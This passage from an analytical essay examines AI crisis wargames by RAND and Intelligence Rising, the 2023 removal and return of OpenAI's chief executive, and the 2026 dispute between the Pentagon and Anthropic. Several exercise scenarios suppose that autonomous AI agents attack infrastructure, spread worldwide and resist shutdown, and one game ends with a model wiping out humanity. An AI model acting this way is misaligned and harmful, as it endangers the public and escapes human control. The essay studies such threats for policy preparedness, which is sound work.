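The online game shows how this can happen. China's player had been considering anonymous cyberattacks on Alphabet. According to the player, Gruetzemacher told him in a private call that other countries would condone military force, and he then attacked the company's headquarters. A facilitator has to decide how other countries would react, and this answer was reasonable because Alphabet had just broken a treaty. But military action by states that fear losing the race is one of the study's main findings, and in this game Gruetzemacher, who co-wrote the study, helped bring it about.

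The players were also an unusual group. They mostly came by word of mouth from circles already interested in AI, and at least 39 of the 43 games included people with expert knowledge of it. All five conference games took place at events for effective altruism, a movement whose members tend to take AI risk seriously. Such players' knowledge makes their moves more realistic, but they have also read many of the same arguments about how an AI race would go.

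The players were mostly Europeans and Americans, who found Western roles easier to play than Chinese ones. Ashton Carter's complaint about Schelling's Berlin games, that both teams were really playing Americans, applies here too. This weakens one of the study's more surprising results, that China's players generally put more effort into safety than the companies did and behaved more predictably than the American government. Partly because of this behavior, the facilitators became more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race, provided that an agreement protected the independence of Western states.

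Avin and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that they had focused on powerful actors and sped up the technology to make the game more dramatic. Real progress turned out closer to the game's pace than to the designers' own estimates at the time. The focus on powerful actors proved less realistic. The later study acknowledges that start-ups were producing many of the best AI systems, while the game included them only as outside shocks.

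Intelligence Rising was always meant mainly for teaching, and the bias matters less for that purpose. TIME's reporter watched 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers play in Paris. An hour in, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan. In the simulated 2027, one team deployed a model without being sure it was safe, and the model wiped out humanity. Gruetzemacher, who was moderating, said he hoped players would leave with "a more visceral sense" of how quickly things could go wrong.

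It is still uncertain whether they do. CSER surveys players before and after games and has promised papers on the results, but it does not appear to have published them. The evidence so far is the facilitators' impression, from talking to players during and just after games, that large changes in belief are possible. Surveys could test that, but if players who were already worried about an AI race left more worried, someone would still have to work out whether the game had taught them something true.

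## RAND's Day After AGI exercises

RAND's Day After AGI exercises are the closest AI counterpart to the ExComm. In each session, ten to 16 people play the Principals Committee for two hours. RAND's Rich Girven says the team ran 52 sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios and totaling more than 1,400 player hours. RAND now says it has run hundreds of sessions.

### A committee without a president

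*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that suits busy officials because they don't need to prepare. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and convenes the meeting. Every other participant gets a post on the committee and speaks for that post's interests, but doesn't have to imitate anyone who has held it. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world that has otherwise barely changed.

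In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on what the intelligence agencies and the public know. The players ask questions, argue about what the government should try to achieve, and discuss courses of action proposed by their fictional staffs. In the second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and the players get a new briefing. At the end, the facilitator asks what they now think of their first response. Some groups also consider what the government could have done before the crisis, as players did in the 1990s.

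Nobody plays the president in RAND's exercises, so a session ends before anyone accepts or rejects the group's recommendation. A RAND session about 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, would have ended with the advisers opposing a trade of the missiles in Turkey, before Kennedy overruled them.

The ExComm's members also had several days to change their minds, whereas 13 players sharing two hours get about nine minutes each, and less after the briefings. The designers write the staff papers, so they largely determine which options the committee looks at first, although players also suggest others.

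### The premise about crises

RAND built the exercises on the premise that American policy on AGI is more likely to develop through crises than through advance measures. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) gives three precedents. The attacks of 11 September 2001 reversed George W. Bush's plan to reduce America's commitments abroad. The Arab uprisings drew Barack Obama back into the Middle East as he was trying to leave it, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended Joe Biden's hopes of a stable relationship with Moscow. Officials could see many of the underlying trends in advance but mostly failed to plan for where they might lead.

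These are good examples of events overturning a president's plans, but Chorev and Predd presumably picked them for that reason. A proper test would also count shocks that barely changed policy and laws that passed without a shock. All three precedents also concern foreign policy, where a president can often change course on his own authority. Binding rules for American AI companies would often need an act of Congress and might then face a court challenge.

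Cybersecurity is a less encouraging precedent. Lawson describes a thirty-year-old script in which catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and only the aftermath can move Washington to act. He considers the script a failure. RAND helped rehearse an early version of it. The crisis in RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* exercise, run six times in 1995, was a conflict between Iran and the United States around the year 2000 over a threat to Saudi Arabia, but no such conflict took place.

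Lawson's criticism works best against people who are sure that a catastrophe is coming and that Congress will act afterwards. RAND's premise assumes much less. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) gives an example from June 2026, when two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days because of the US government. That episode concerned two particular models, which is closer to RAND's scenario than to a general law passed in advance. A real intrusion involving OpenAI followed in July.

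The premise looks roughly right for the United States in 2026, though the evidence is thin. The exercises can't add to that evidence, because every session begins with a crisis that nobody has prevented and a group of people who have to respond.

### Robot Insurgency

The Robot Insurgency scenario opens with a cyberattack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. The attackers have targeted cyber-physical systems, which are machines controlled by software, such as driverless cars, drones, robots and the equipment that runs water and power supplies. An intelligence assessment describes similar attacks around the world. The players have to advise the president while nobody knows who is responsible.

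A week later in the story, the committee meets again and learns that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They have no known motive and do not communicate.

RAND ran this scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with very different groups.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
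|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Only 17 of the 50 players took part as current or former officials. The fourth group was all officials, while the third had nine junior analysts and nobody who had been a principal. Smith and colleagues don't report the results by group, so when a point came up in only one or two runs, readers can't tell whether experience in high office was a factor.

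A more serious gap is that the player categories include nobody from an AI company, a robot manufacturer or a power utility. RAND invited officials from the Departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies, along with researchers from universities and think tanks.

The players' main problem in the first turn was working out whom to blame. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to respond by moving first in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. It would be very hard to mobilise against China near Taiwan and ask it for close cooperation in the same week. This problem came up in all four runs, so it doesn't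 seem to depend on who was playing.

Some measures made sense whoever was responsible. The government could strengthen the defences around critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But these steps left the main choice open, and the players felt some pressure to make it quickly. They said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive and preventive action. A committee that expects another attack has a reason to strike soon, but the most obvious suspect may be the country whose help it needs most.

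The second briefing then confirms that AI agents were responsible. In a real crisis, officials might learn only that the evidence is mixed, as they do in the AI Futures Project's 2026 story.

### What the committee lacked

In all four runs, the players wanted to shut down machines that the attackers might have infected, but doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which systems were in use, which of them were vulnerable, or how to switch off the riskiest ones without switching off everything. With nothing better available, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors, which names industries but doesn't identify the individual systems to shut down.

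A shutdown would also need the cooperation of the companies that build, sell and operate the machines. Some of those companies are probably abroad. Several players suggested building physical switches into the machines, since an AI that had taken over the software might ignore an electronic command. Two groups raised concerns about security and civil rights. If officials had a switch that could stop every delivery robot in a city, a later attacker could use it too.

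The committee also lacked knowledge. Many players pointed out that most people who understand advanced AI work for private companies, and that the government would need the owners of affected networks to tell it what the AI was doing. The players wanted to capture copies of the AI and study them quickly, but they weren't sure whether the government should build its own team for this or borrow the companies' experts. The underlying difficulty, which one speaker in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* mentions, is that the government isn't developing the technology. Kennedy's advisers, by contrast, could rely on the government's own analysts to interpret the photographs of Cuba.

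Finally, the players had no plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems. They wanted one, but believed the government had not yet done the thinking it would require. In the second turn, they tried to work out how to attack the AI itself. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area and would presumably damage much of what the committee was trying to protect. They also wished the US government had already set up a private channel to Beijing for such emergencies.

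One group noticed that by the second turn, the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so the committee might have no safe way to send instructions.

In the two groups that discussed the public, members disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines. Some saw this as civil defence, while others worried that people would destroy equipment the country needed. The committee could give advice, but millions of people would decide for themselves what to do with their own machines, such as cars.

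If the president agrees with a Principals Committee's advice, federal agencies and the armed forces will mostly follow it, but almost everything else in Robot Insurgency depends on people outside the meeting, many of whom have no duty to obey. The shutdown of June 2026 suggests that the government has much more control over a leading American model, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers can switch it off for everyone at once. No company can do that for every drone and water pump in the country. Rasser's title calls for an option between doing nothing and shutting AI down, which is much the same as what the players wanted, to switch off some systems and leave the rest running.

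### Moonshots, a virus and lost jobs

In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on a scenario they ran six times, in which nobody has attacked the United States. In the first turn, intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to build AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company passes a performance threshold that it says amounts to AGI and asks for direct government support.

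The committee has more influence here than in Robot Insurgency, because the company wants things the government can provide. Players often recommended investment and looser energy regulations, and saw ways to give AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. But they first had to judge whether the company's claim was true, and the company clearly stood to gain if they believed it.

Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. The better choice depended largely on whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage, which none of the players could know.

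In Two Moonshots, the players' sense of the deadline depended partly on how each of them defined AGI. Those who thought it gave a decisive advantage to whoever got there first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. The players could have debated the definition for longer, whereas in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 Soviet construction crews set most of the pace. A committee that believes it has no time is likely to leave out agencies, lawyers and legislators who would otherwise have had a say, so the belief that a few people must decide can be partly self-fulfilling.

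*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI is released by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players had to judge whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people most likely to misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. That is sensible because a committee can't undo the release of a virus, but an early warning system has to be running before the committee has a reason to meet.

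The largest set of games fits least well with the idea of a single decisive meeting. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games about economic disruption, in which people may lose their jobs and their confidence in institutions. Officials can decide how to help workers who have lost their jobs to AI, but the number of those workers depends on separate decisions by individual employers.

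RAND has also studied what those companies could do. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, by Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), draws on interviews, a literature review and observations from five RAND tabletop exercises. They conclude that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks in time, because private firms do most of the advanced research and most of the effects appear where the state lacks direct control. Predd also co-wrote the Robot Insurgency report, so this conclusion comes from within the project.

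The recommendations are fairly mundane. Big buyers, investors and insurers could ask AI developers for evidence of safety before doing business with them. Even a small company that uses AI could put a named executive in charge of it, keep a list of where it uses AI, and make sure that a person can override anything important. These measures would provide much of what the Robot Insurgency players were missing. For example, a committee in Washington could ask a water company to take its pumps off AI control if the company knows which pumps those are and has somebody on the night shift who can work them by hand. The committee can do little within a week to help thousands of companies that have not made such preparations.

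This complicates RAND's premise, because most of what the players wished for has to be arranged in advance. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* reports as a common finding that the tools and plans for a crisis must exist long before it arrives. Smith and colleagues would reply that contingency planning differs from trying to settle AI policy beforehand, and a back channel to Beijing is indeed much easier to arrange than a treaty. But physical switches inside privately owned robots would probably require a law or an industry standard, and both usually take years.

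### Cabinets in three European countries

RAND Europe used the method in Germany, the Netherlands and France, working with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members over two turns (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). A cabinet can usually decide many matters itself, whereas the Principals Committee has to persuade a president.

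Criminals in the scenario are using FlowGPT, a fictional advanced model, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government has publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so acting against the company would mean admitting a failure of oversight and damaging a national asset. Its officials also have no independent way to measure how dangerous the model is, so they have to rely on what the developer chooses to tell them.

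In the second turn, a competitor appears with the same capabilities, few safety restrictions and open weights, and the government loses the leverage it had in the first turn. This is probably the clearest demonstration of reach in any of RAND's exercises, because the same cabinet faces much the same threat twice, first with a company it can pressure and then without one. The cabinet still has all its legal powers in the second turn but hardly anyone useful to apply them to.

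The officials spent time arguing about whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, and afterwards they wanted governments to agree on thresholds in advance. This is reasonable, but Schelling's test of a similar agreement suggests that officials might then argue about which threshold they had reached. A threshold for AI would also need reliable measurements, which the officials in the exercises didn't have.

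They also wanted international cooperation, but negotiations moved too slowly for the crisis. They had to consider whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with close allies or much more widely, even with possible adversaries.

| Exercise | Runs | Crisis | Main question for the players | Who else had to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China's AGI programme, then an American company's claim to have AGI | Race China or seek an understanding? | The company and China |
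| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Deadly cyberattack, then the discovery that AI agents did it | Who is responsible? | Owners of machines and networks, and China |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | Pandemic from an AI-designed virus, and a race for similar weapons | Restrict AI models or pursue particular groups? | AI developers and foreign governments |
| European cabinets | 3 | Criminal use of a state-backed model, then an open-weight rival | Is this a national crisis? | The developer, other governments and anyone with a copy of the rival model |

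### Limits of the method

Girven describes the aim as preparedness, not prediction, and the evidence suits preparedness much better than forecasting. The reports on Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency, Viral Uplift and economic disruption cover a total of 46 runs, a small share of the hundreds that RAND has held. In late 2025, Girven listed Cyber Surprise among the scenarios that did not yet have a report.

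RAND's analysts watch a session, review the notetaker's notes, and pick out the judgments that most shaped the discussion. This is a reasonable way to collect ideas, but it depends heavily on the analysts' own sense of what mattered. They also made small changes to Robot Insurgency between runs, so differences between the four groups could be due to the script as well as the players.

Because the players can't change the plot, the sessions can't measure what a committee's decision would achieve. The AI agents spread around the world regardless of what the committee recommended a week earlier. The players can offer only informed opinion about how much they could influence events, though former deputy secretaries' opinions on this are worth having. As in the Day After exercises of the 1990s, there is also no opposing team to misread the players' intentions.

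RAND also asks each group what it needed to know, what capabilities it wished for and which plans somebody should write, so the answers are lists of information, capabilities and plans. The Canadian workshop that CIGI helped to run in March 2025 used another format and produced quite different recommendations. About 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives spent a day comparing five possible futures for AI, with no single emergency to manage. They proposed arms-control agreements, a system for authorising the most dangerous AI before anyone builds it, and checks to stop a chief executive or political leader from taking control of it. The format doesn't explain all of the difference, since the participants and the country were different too, but people who have spent two hours in a simulated crisis are likely to ask for better tools for handling crises.

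RAND paid for the Robot Insurgency work from its own income and from gifts, including some from Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, both prominent funders of work on AI risk. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings. The team itself chose to emphasise loss of control over AI, because it thought the danger could be very large even though nobody knows what form it would take. That choice isn't evidence that a robot insurgency is likely.

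Smith and colleagues plan to run the scenario again with some of the preparations that earlier groups lacked. Some groups might be able to trace the attack quickly, and others might get a prepared response plan to criticise. Comparing their results with the earlier ones would help show which preparations make a difference. RAND could also give seats to an AI company and a robot manufacturer that are free to refuse requests, to learn more about reach.

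## The OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman, November 2023

On Friday, 17 November 2023, four directors of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Wednesday he had his job back, and three of the four directors were leaving the board. Unlike the players in RAND's exercises, these directors needed nobody's approval, and their decision took effect at once. The episode is therefore a good test of how much control formal power over a frontier firm gives in practice.

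### The directors and their powers

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board still governed the whole organization. When it announced Altman's dismissal, OpenAI (2023) restated that most directors were independent, that the independent directors held no shares, and that the board's basic responsibility was to the mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. Microsoft, which invested $13 billion over five years, had no seat on the board.

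Choosing and dismissing a chief executive is ordinary work for such a board. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that directors may properly dismiss a chief executive if they conclude he is not advancing a nonprofit's mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, but OpenAI's own later review reached the same conclusion on this point.

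The board had six members, including Altman and its chairman, Greg Brockman, who was also the company's president. The other four, who removed both men from the board, were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology.

Sutskever testified in October 2025 that for at least a year he had considered proposing Altman's removal. It had not seemed feasible until several other directors left, for unrelated reasons, and most of those remaining were not obviously friendly with Altman. So the directors acted when they had the votes, rather than to meet a deadline set by someone outside the board.

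### What they knew, and why they kept it secret

The independent directors had asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo. In it, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions about his conduct, he would "find a way to make them disappear". This fear probably also explains some of the hurry, since every extra day of inquiry gave Altman another chance to find out. Sutskever himself attributed the hurry to the board's inexperience.

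Secrecy weakened the evidence, because the directors could not question many people without alerting Altman, whom they were investigating. Sutskever's memo suggested people the directors might talk to, but he did not speak to several of them himself and recalled no discussion with the other directors about doing so. One of his complaints concerned whether the GPT-4 Turbo model needed an internal safety review. He had heard the story from Murati, and by 2025 he accepted that he had never known first-hand whether the review took place or what Altman's position on it was.

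### From Friday to Wednesday

On Friday the 17th, the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and that Murati would become interim chief executive. The directors expected a smooth handover, with Brockman staying on as president. Brockman quit the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) cited a report that three more people had left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had no warning. He later told the court that the board's handling of the removal was "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*.

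By Saturday Microsoft had the papers for a new subsidiary ready to file when the state office opened on Monday. Slashdot's *The Microsoft-OpenAI Files* quotes an account of the court documents that revealed this. McCauley testified that the directors were hearing reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

That weekend the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with its rival Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. Sutskever opposed the idea and did not know which side had suggested it. He recalled that the other directors were much more supportive. But Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended very quickly.

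On Sunday the 19th, Altman and Brockman were negotiating with the board over a return. That morning, Kahn (2023) judged that Microsoft had the decisive leverage even without a board seat (*In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI*). Murati was by now pushing for Altman's reinstatement, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch.

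The talks collapsed at about three o'clock on Monday morning, New York time, according to Fortune (2023). Microsoft then announced that Altman would run its new advanced AI research team. Most of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and Brockman and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, according to press reports. Fortune (2023) reported on Monday that the signatories included Murati and Sutskever, who said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. He testified in 2026 that he had signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Fortune (2026).

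The board appointed two interim chief executives in four days, and neither would defend its decision. Shear, the second, wrote publicly that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, and he threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing, as *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* recounts.

On Tuesday the 21st Altman and three Microsoft executives discussed by text message who should sit on a new board. GeekWire published the names after the court unsealed them. Microsoft's technology chief gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella testified that he had objected to her and one other candidate because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. By evening Altman was proposing a board of three: Bret Taylor, a technology executive; Larry Summers, a former treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Microsoft's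 president thought Summers was too mercurial. Altman wasn't enthusiastic either, but he wanted to save the company and asked whether the others could accept it.

The board agreed that day to take Altman back. On Wednesday the 22nd he was chief executive again, though without a board seat. D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors to keep his seat. Fortune (2023) concluded that financial interests had prevailed and that OpenAI would move further from its origins as a company that put safety first.

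### Why the board could not keep its decision

Altman's dismissal was legally valid, but the directors reversed it themselves because their control of OpenAI would have meant little without researchers, computers and money, all of which other people could take away.

Sutskever told the court, "If there is no funding, there is no big computer," and compared the difference that capital makes to the difference between an ant and a cat. OpenAI got much of its funding and computing power from Microsoft. Other investors also had reason to worry, but the court documents show Microsoft's influence in by far the most detail.

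Microsoft's job offer made the staff's threat to resign believable. An employee who resigns alone in protest loses a salary and colleagues, and has little effect on the company. If everyone can move to the same new employer and continue the same work, each of them loses much less by resigning, and each new signature makes the others safer. Nadella testified that he feared a mass departure and wanted to "hang on to the band", partly to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk.

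Employees also held shares that could have become worthless. Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the courtroom that Josh Achiam, who joined in 2017, had sold more than $10 million of his shares by the time of the trial. Sutskever said he was not worried about losing his own stake, so money was not everyone's motive.

The directors could have refused to give way and let OpenAI collapse. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives told them that losing Altman would destroy the company, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, in effect, that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Her position was coherent, because a charity's director has no duty to enrich shareholders. But after a collapse, most of the same researchers would have gone to Microsoft to do much the same work, with no nonprofit board above them. The research would probably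 have been delayed by only a few months. Nadella testified that Microsoft would still have had its position in the technology if OpenAI had collapsed.

The board failed partly because it handled the removal poorly. Nadella said he never got a specific explanation, and the directors might have kept a few allies if they had told Microsoft and the staff what was in the memo. But this probably would not have been enough, since Murati had supplied most of the evidence and still signed the letter.

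The directors also misjudged how the staff would react. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. The officials in *AI 2027* do better, since they drop their plan to replace OpenBrain's chief executive as soon as employees protest.

### The directors' account and the review

The former directors have said they made their decision because they gradually lost trust in Altman. Toner told the court that no single event caused this, and described a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. Lopatto (2026) reported her testimony that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because the board was often poorly informed. McCauley described lying, repeated crises that she attributed to Altman's behaviour, and a culture in which others had begun to copy his dishonesty. She doubted that the board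 was exercising meaningful oversight of the for-profit arm when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.

The new board commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale, which conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the previous board removed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors. It found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion and that their public statement accurately gave their reasons. But they had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders and without making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond, and they had not foreseen that the dismissal would destabilise the company. WilmerHale concluded that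 Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

These two accounts are more compatible than the dispute between the people involved suggests. A board with no complaint about any particular product can still decide that it cannot oversee safety if it doubts what the chief executive tells it. Finding that Altman's conduct did not require his removal is also different from finding that the directors were wrong to remove him. The new board nevertheless expressed full confidence in Altman and gave him back his board seat.

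According to OpenAI (2023), Taylor and Summers oversaw the review. Both had joined the board under the deal Altman negotiated for his return. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence. Still, the public has only the committee's summary, so outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale weighed the evidence about Altman's honesty.

Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich insiders, put much of the missing detail on record but did not settle who was right in 2023. The jury sided with OpenAI in an advisory verdict, the judge adopted it, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

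### The committee that can stop a release

OpenAI changed its structure again in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation, a profit-making company with a stated public purpose. The foundation can appoint and remove the corporation's directors, so a board could still dismiss Altman. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 concessions. One requires the corporation's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding on safety and security.

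Under the agreements with the attorneys general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk by any means up to and including halting a release. OpenAI decided in 2024 to make it an independent board committee led by Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee had four members when Fortune (2025) described its authority to stop new systems it finds unsafe.

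The committee has used its authority, at least mildly. Kolter testified on 12 May 2026 that it had twice formally requested delays to models, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of the restructuring that quotes the transcript, calls this encouraging but notes that OpenAI had not disclosed when or why the committee stepped in. The company also has not published the contract that defines the committee's powers.

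A delay to a model's release is much easier to enforce than a CEO's dismissal. Few researchers would resign because their model came out a month late, and the company can keep training and earning money in the meantime. The power to delay may therefore be more useful in practice than the broader power to dismiss, which failed in 2023.

But the committee shares a weakness with the old board. It depends on the company for information. Kolter told the court that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, but they work for the company. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the critics say it has no publicly known dedicated staff. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later evaluated AI models for the US government. He should find it easier than most directors to tell when a reassuring test result is worthless.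 He and Kolter are the only foundation directors without a vote on the company's board.

The foundation's stake in the company is worth close to $200 billion, so a long halt to an important model could cost the foundation a great deal of money. Employees and investors could also lose enough money that they would resist, as they did in 2023. Two delays that met no objection are weak evidence of how the committee would fare against such resistance.

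## Two US government decisions of 2026: the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic and the White House order on AI

In the first half of 2026, senior American officials twice tried to settle a question about AI, each time within a few days. In February the Pentagon gave Anthropic three days to change the terms on which the military could use its models. In May President Trump withdrew an order on government review of new models on the day he was due to sign it. OpenAI's directors had lost in 2023 to people who controlled money and computers, but the federal government has laws, contracts and a very large budget. If any small group can impose a lasting decision on a frontier firm, these officials should be able to.

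### The terms in dispute

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, in 2024. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

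The dispute began in January 2026, when Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (formerly called the secretary of defense), told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this chronology from a later court opinion. The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about whether a supplier could forbid uses that the law allowed.

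Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on Tuesday, 24 February, and gave him until 5.01 p.m. on Friday. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was threatening either to cut ties and declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act to make the company adapt its model to the military's needs. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the Pentagon would be excluding Claude as a risk in one case and forcing Anthropic to supply it in the other. One official told Axios that the talks were continuing only because "we need them and we need them now".

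Nothing outside the department required a decision that Friday. Tech Brew (2026) quoted an observer who pointed out that the country was not at war and that no asteroid was about to land. Unlike Kennedy in 1962, Hegseth could easily have extended his deadline.

### After the deadline

Amodei refused a day before the deadline, saying his company "cannot in good conscience accede" (Fortune, 2026). On Friday Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain label, which officials typically reserve for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The government also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

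Hegseth made a formal determination on 3 March. Three days later his chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. This gave the department, which had needed Claude "now", until September to stop using it.

Rival firms had already weakened Anthropic's position. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported during the week of the ultimatum that Anthropic was the last of its peers not supplying a new internal military network. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems a day after the government punished Anthropic, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

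The industry gave Anthropic more support in court. Anthropic (2026) listed OpenAI employees among those supporting its request to suspend the label, and Industry Trade Associations (2026) filed a brief supporting it. A company has good reasons to take a rival's contract and still oppose how the rival lost it, because it may be the next to disagree with a secretary of war. But Hegseth's ultimatum depended partly on choices that other companies had already made. If they had all insisted on Anthropic's two prohibitions in February, he would have had no company to replace it with.

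### Two designations and two courts

The department relied on two separate legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| First ruling | 26 March: injunction for Anthropic | 8 April: refused to suspend the label |
| Main ruling | August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| View of the government's case | The record was "slim" | The department had "ample support" |

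In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The case in Washington concerned a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing, and the court's September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it.

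The Washington judges had leaned towards the government since April. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes their reasoning, which weighed limited financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military gets AI "during an active military conflict". Hegseth had made his decision without such an emergency. There was none in February, but the one that had arisen by April helped to protect the decision.

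Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it a black box. They formed the majority in September. Their worry is reasonable, but it applies equally to any model that replaces Claude. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and dissented.

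Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, record that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

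### What the ultimatum settled

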